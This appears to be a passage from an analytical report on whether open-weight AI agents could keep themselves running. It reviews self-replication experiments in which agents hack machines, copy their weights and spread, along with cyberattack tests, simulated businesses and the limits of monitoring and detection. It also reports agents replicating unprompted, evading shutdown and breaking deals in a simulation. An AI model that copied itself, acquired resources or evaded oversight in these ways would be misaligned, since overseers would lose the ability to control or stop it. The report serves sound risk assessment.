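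None of the agents in METR's collection took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. Self-hosted agents keep the same kinds of records, but their owners would have to set up the monitoring themselves. They could store the logs on a machine the agent cannot reach and have a second model search them every day.

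## Whether an agent could keep itself running

The owner of an unattended agent still pays for the server, restarts the program after a crash and decides what the agent is for. An agent that sustained itself would have to do all of this alone, possibly while people tried to stop it.

| Need | Agent that its owner leaves running | Agent that sustains itself |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | The owner downloads them | It downloads them or copies its own |
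| Computing power | The owner buys or rents a machine | It rents a machine or breaks into one |
| Money or stolen access | The owner pays the bills | It earns enough to pay, or uses machines without paying |
| Repair | The owner restarts and updates it | It fixes its own faults, or a copy takes over |
| A lasting goal | The owner sets the task and can repeat it | It keeps to the task for weeks with no reminder |

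*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) describes two ways a self-replicating agent could arise. Someone could release it on purpose, as people already release computer worms, or an agent could start copying itself on its own initiative. METR's 2024 threat model for this, called "rogue replication", covers agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

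RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, divides an agent's ability to keep itself running into four parts: obtaining resources, obtaining the weights, deploying them on new computers, and persisting there. According to Air and colleagues, the closed model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a pass@10 above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This result makes the model sound more capable than it is, because pass@10 is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 6.7 percent of the time has a pass@10 of 50 percent. RepliBench also scores each skill separately, and an agent with a 50 percent chance at each of four stages would get through all of them only 6 percent of the time.

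An open-weight model has an advantage in keeping itself running because its weights are on a public website, whereas a closed model would have to steal its own from the company that guards them. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent, unprompted, downloaded its weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was on.

Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile given this ability lower priority. Anthropic's safety policy at first listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version drops it. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

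### Copying to a machine the testers supplied

The first widely discussed tests came from Fudan University in Shanghai. Its 2024 report, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, reported that agents built on two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, had copied themselves. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) then tested 32 systems ten times each, and 11 of them copied themselves at least once. Qwen2.5-32B and a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model each succeeded seven times. Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times.

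A trial succeeded if a separate copy of both the model and its agent program was running and answered a greeting. The agents had to work out the steps themselves, including identifying required software that the researchers had deliberately left off the list of requirements. The count of 11 may be too low because each system had only ten trials, and a system with a true success rate of 10 percent would fail all ten about a third of the time.

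The researchers helped the agents considerably by giving each one a passkey for a login service on the local network. The service then assigned the agent an isolated section of the same physical server with its own graphics processor. Earlier tests of this stage by Google DeepMind and METR had involved commercial cloud services, and OpenAI's had involved a Bitcoin wallet. Pan and colleagues argue that those tests found little risk partly because the companies had not drawn out their models' full abilities. The difference in what the agents had to obtain explains the results at least as well. The Fudan results show that by 2025 a mid-sized open-weight model could do the ordinary system administration needed to install itself on a computer that was ready for it.

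Other researchers tested whether agents copy themselves without being told to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) put more than 20 agents under operational pressure and gave them access to software that runs copies of a program across many machines. Air and colleagues report that over half of the agents tried to replicate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports a similar test, in which Qwen2.5-72B created too many copies in every run and Qwen3-32B did so in 80 percent of runs. Llama models made at most three copies. A human administrator would also add copies of an overloaded service, so these results are stronger evidence of poor restraint than of any tendency to survive. AISI has reported no spontaneous replication attempts in its own evaluations, although the success rate of models told to try rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

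### Copying to a machine the agent had to break into

Air and colleagues removed one of the main forms of help that agents had in the Fudan tests by requiring their agents to gain access to the second machine before copying anything to it. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments, and the table gives the results for the first target.

| Model | Weights | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
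|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | open | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | open | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | open | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | open | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

A measure of ability can reasonably exclude the refusals, because anyone with the weights can train them away. The smaller Qwen model's lead over the 122-billion-parameter one could be due to chance.

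Breaking into the target was often easier than producing a working copy there. The 122-billion-parameter model gained full control of the target in 64 percent of the runs it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19 percent. Qwen3.6-27B transferred its weights in 27 runs and got the copy to answer in 16. Air and colleagues attribute most failures at this stage to a full context window or a transfer that took too long. Better harnesses and larger context windows could fix both problems.

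A copy that answers requests may still be a poor agent, for the same reasons that a human owner's first installation often is, so the researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. With the 122-billion model, second-generation agents succeeded in 9 percent of the runs they did not refuse, and third-generation agents in 6 percent. Multiplying these rates by the first generation's gives about a 0.1 percent chance that a chain with one attempt at each step reaches the third machine. The third-generation agents also refused 327 of 421 runs, so a chain can end because a copy refuses to continue it.

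Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain outside the laboratory set-up. After a single prompt and with no further help, it spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. At a success rate of 33 percent per step, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts, so this run shows only that a chain can work.

The targets were much easier than real ones. Each was a web application with one simple flaw, no defences, and login details for the whole machine stored where the agent could reach them. The prompt named the target, and every target had a graphics processor large enough to run the model, which few servers on the internet have.

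That last condition may matter most for whether copies could spread. If each copy tries n suitable machines before someone stops it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of copies grows only if

n · p > 1

At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate, each copy would need to try more than three suitable machines to replicate once, on average. At the third generation's 6 percent success rate, it would need to try at least 17. One replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so time would not be the obstacle. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck would be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with the right processors, but they did not test that step.

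More capable models need larger machines, which are harder to find. Kimi K3 would need a server with eight of the newest data-centre processors. An agent could install a smaller model in its place, as Claude Opus 4.6 in effect did. It had no access to its own weights, so its 81 percent success rate is for installing Qwen3.5-122B. But the next step would then depend on Qwen, which succeeded 19 percent of the time.

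Researchers disagree about whether anyone would notice a model spreading covertly. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, expects the spread of a current large model to be easy to detect because of the computing power it uses. Air and colleagues, writing six months earlier, were less confident. They noted that companies working with AI routinely move and run large model files, and they cited a median of ten days for businesses to detect an intrusion. Both could be right, depending on the victim. A firm whose rented processors suddenly slow down has an immediate reason to investigate, but a firm that leaves them idle may not check them until it receives the bill.

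### Attacking a whole network

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a harder form of access, using a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The agencies estimate that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Kimi K3 completed all 32 in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. Two closed models had done so in six and seven of their ten attempts.

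With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 40 percent. K3 averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the best US models, but TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so K3 was further from finishing than its average suggests. The agencies conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access.

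This test network also had no defenders, and the agent was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. With a 10 percent success rate and no consequences for failure, an agent that tried 22 times would have a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, the first failed attempt may lead someone to block that route into the network.

K3 also failed to reach the most serious level of attack on any of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, whereas the strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20. Open-weight models may soon overcome this weakness. According to a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in October 2026, GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received.

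Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier on cyber tasks are fairly close. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI puts it at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On long attacks against simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer of these networks, but that comparison is more relevant here because an agent that had to sustain itself would face long tasks.

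GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of the 32 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI also warns that the lag it measured does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

Opus 4.6, which produced 81 percent working copies, came out in February 2026. If open-weight models do lag by four to seven months, they would match it between June and September, so they should already have reached that level. But nobody has published that replication test for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and GLM-5.2 is about six times the size of the largest model that Air and colleagues copied.

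### Earning enough to pay for a server

An agent that rents its computing power honestly needs no hacking skill, but it has to cover its costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives the condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is the expected revenue over some period. The costs are, in order, running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, payment fees, and work wasted on failed attempts.

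Simulated businesses give some idea of the revenue. *Vending-Bench* (2025) had models run a vending machine and found that their performance often deteriorated over long runs, even though each decision was simple. Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Open-weight models now get through such tests:

| Test | Best open-weight result | Closed model for comparison |
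|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2, final balance | GLM-5.1: $5,634 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: $7,204 |
| AhaBench, profit over a year with disruptions | GLM-5.1: $2,884 | not given |
| E-Commerce Bench, final assets | GLM-5.2: 301,000 yuan | GPT-5.6 Sol: 1,431,000 yuan |

The Vending-Bench 2 figures are averages over five runs and come from *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a secondhand summary of the leaderboard in the first half of 2026. The test's makers estimate that a strong human strategy could reach $63,000 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. GLM-5.1's balance is about 9 percent of that amount.

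Good open-weight models seem to have become reliable at this work. In *AhaBench* (2026), GLM-5.1 finished the year in all five runs, while DeepSeek-V3.2 ended close to bankruptcy. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), neither GLM-5.1 nor GLM-5.2 went bankrupt in 15 runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each went bankrupt in two of five. Avoiding bankruptcy matters more here than average profit, because an agent that cannot pay its host stops running. Oddly, GLM-5.2 ended with far less money at its highest reasoning setting (115,000 yuan) than at the setting below it.

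GLM-5.1's earnings would not pay for its own server. The GLM-5 models need about 372 GB at 4 bits, which fits on two B300 processors. At the $6 an hour assumed earlier for each, the two processors cost about $105,000 a year. Vending-Bench 2 already charges agents $100 per million output tokens, far more than hosts charge for open-weight models, so subtracting the server from the final balance would charge GLM-5.1 twice for computing. If it wrote the 60 to 100 million tokens typical of a run, it paid $6,000 to $10,000 for them. Adding that back to its balance gives at most about $15,600, enough for the two processors for 54 days.

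The shortfall is smaller than it looks, because running one vending machine would leave the server idle most of the time. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, writing 100 million tokens takes under 12 days. An agent that ran seven to ten such businesses at once could cover the rent if each did as well as the first. A smaller model would cost much less to run. Air and colleagues put the rent for a processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. But GLM-5.1 has nearly 28 times as many parameters, so its profits don't indicate how much the smaller model could earn.

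The agent could also buy tokens from a hosting company instead of renting a server. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens, most of them presumably re-sent input, costs $46 with GLM-5.2. At that price, an agent running a modest business could pay for its own model. But it would depend on the host. *Self-Sovereign Agent* identifies this dependence as the weak point of an agent with money, because closing the account or shutting down the machine stops the agent, whatever its balance.

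All these tests also give the agent a business that already has money, suppliers, customers and a way to take payments. An agent outside these tests would have to find something people want to buy, then open accounts with banks and cloud companies that often ask for proof of identity. It would also have competitors. In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs, which makes Vending-Bench, had Kimi K3 compete with two closed models. Claude Opus 5 finished first with $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements with its rivals, and K3 broke one.

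### Repairing faults and keeping to a goal

Tests of whether agents can fix problems that arise as they run have lasted hours or days. The Fudan agents installed missing software and resolved conflicts between programs within a two-hour limit. Engineers supported Kimi K2.6's five-day run on Moonshot's own systems. For K3, Moonshot's Kimi site describes a single 48-hour run in which the model designed a small computer chip and checked it in simulation. These runs show that an open-weight agent can keep working toward a demanding goal for two days when tools keep measuring its progress. The agents did not face expired passwords, price increases or changes to a supplier's website, which tend to stop unattended software after a few weeks.

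An agent with a 5 percent chance each day of a fault it cannot repair has a 21 percent chance of lasting 30 days, and lasts 20 days on average. If each agent sets up more than one working replacement in that time, the group can survive even as individual agents fail. Replication can therefore partly replace repair, but it works less well if the copies fail together. They have the same weights and instructions, and may pay from the same account, so one fault or one closed account could stop them all.

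The copies would not improve with time either. Hintze points out that copying a weight file is exact, so it produces no variation for selection to act on. The alternative is for a model to train its successor. Several leading models, and two open-weight ones of about 30 billion parameters, could write a program that trains a tiny language model to reproduce itself, but none of the 18 smaller models that Hintze ran locally could. The tiny models could only repeat the cycle. Passing on the abilities of even a 0.6-billion-parameter model took billions of tokens and days of processor time, and the successor learned only part of what the original could do. For now, downloading a newer model would be a better way for an open-weight agent to upgrade itself.

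An agent can pass its goal to a copy more easily than it can keep that goal through a long run. In the chain across four machines, each agent passed on the original prompt word for word, so the last copy had the same instructions as the first. Within one long run, an agent can lose its instructions as the record grows and the harness shortens it. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark of self-replication in open-weight and closed models, identifies context retention as a significant obstacle to persistent self-replication. Context windows have grown since then, but Air and colleagues also found that context was a common cause of failure.

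### Whether the parts only need joining

The case for taking self-sustaining agents seriously now is that open-weight models have done nearly every part of the task at least once. A 27-billion-parameter model has broken into simple targets, copied itself and had the copies continue the process. A larger one has made money in simulated businesses without going bankrupt, and K3 has taken over an entire company network. The weights and harnesses are free, and renting a suitable processor for a day costs less than a restaurant meal for two. The remaining gaps look like ordinary engineering problems, and open-weight models have been closing such gaps in months. A low success rate offers little comfort, because anyone can start as many attempts as they can pay for, and no provider can withdraw the model after one of them works.

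There are specific reasons to doubt that these results show an agent could keep itself running. Each test removed a different obstacle, and different models succeeded. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to machines with a planted flaw and a suitable processor, GLM-5.1 made its profit in a shop that someone else had set up, and K3 attacked a network that nobody was defending. No single model has shown all these abilities, and it is hard to find machines that can run the largest ones. The obstacles left out of the tests also react to the agent, unlike a technical problem such as a missing software package. A defender who notices an intrusion closes the hole and looks for others, and a bank that suspects fraud freezes the account. Success draws attention, so results from passive test environments may not carry over even as models improve.

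The two arguments fit different situations. A person who wanted to release such an agent could give it a first server, some money, an account in a real name and a list of targets, which is much of what the tests supplied. The evidence that the parts exist mostly addresses this case, and the main doubts concern the shortage of suitable machines and how quickly people would respond. An agent acting alone would have to get past identity checks, earn enough to rent its servers and keep running for weeks while people tried to remove it. No published test has covered all of this with an open-weight model. A more informative experiment would give one model a small budget on a closed network, charge it real prices for computing power and have defenders try to remove it over a month.
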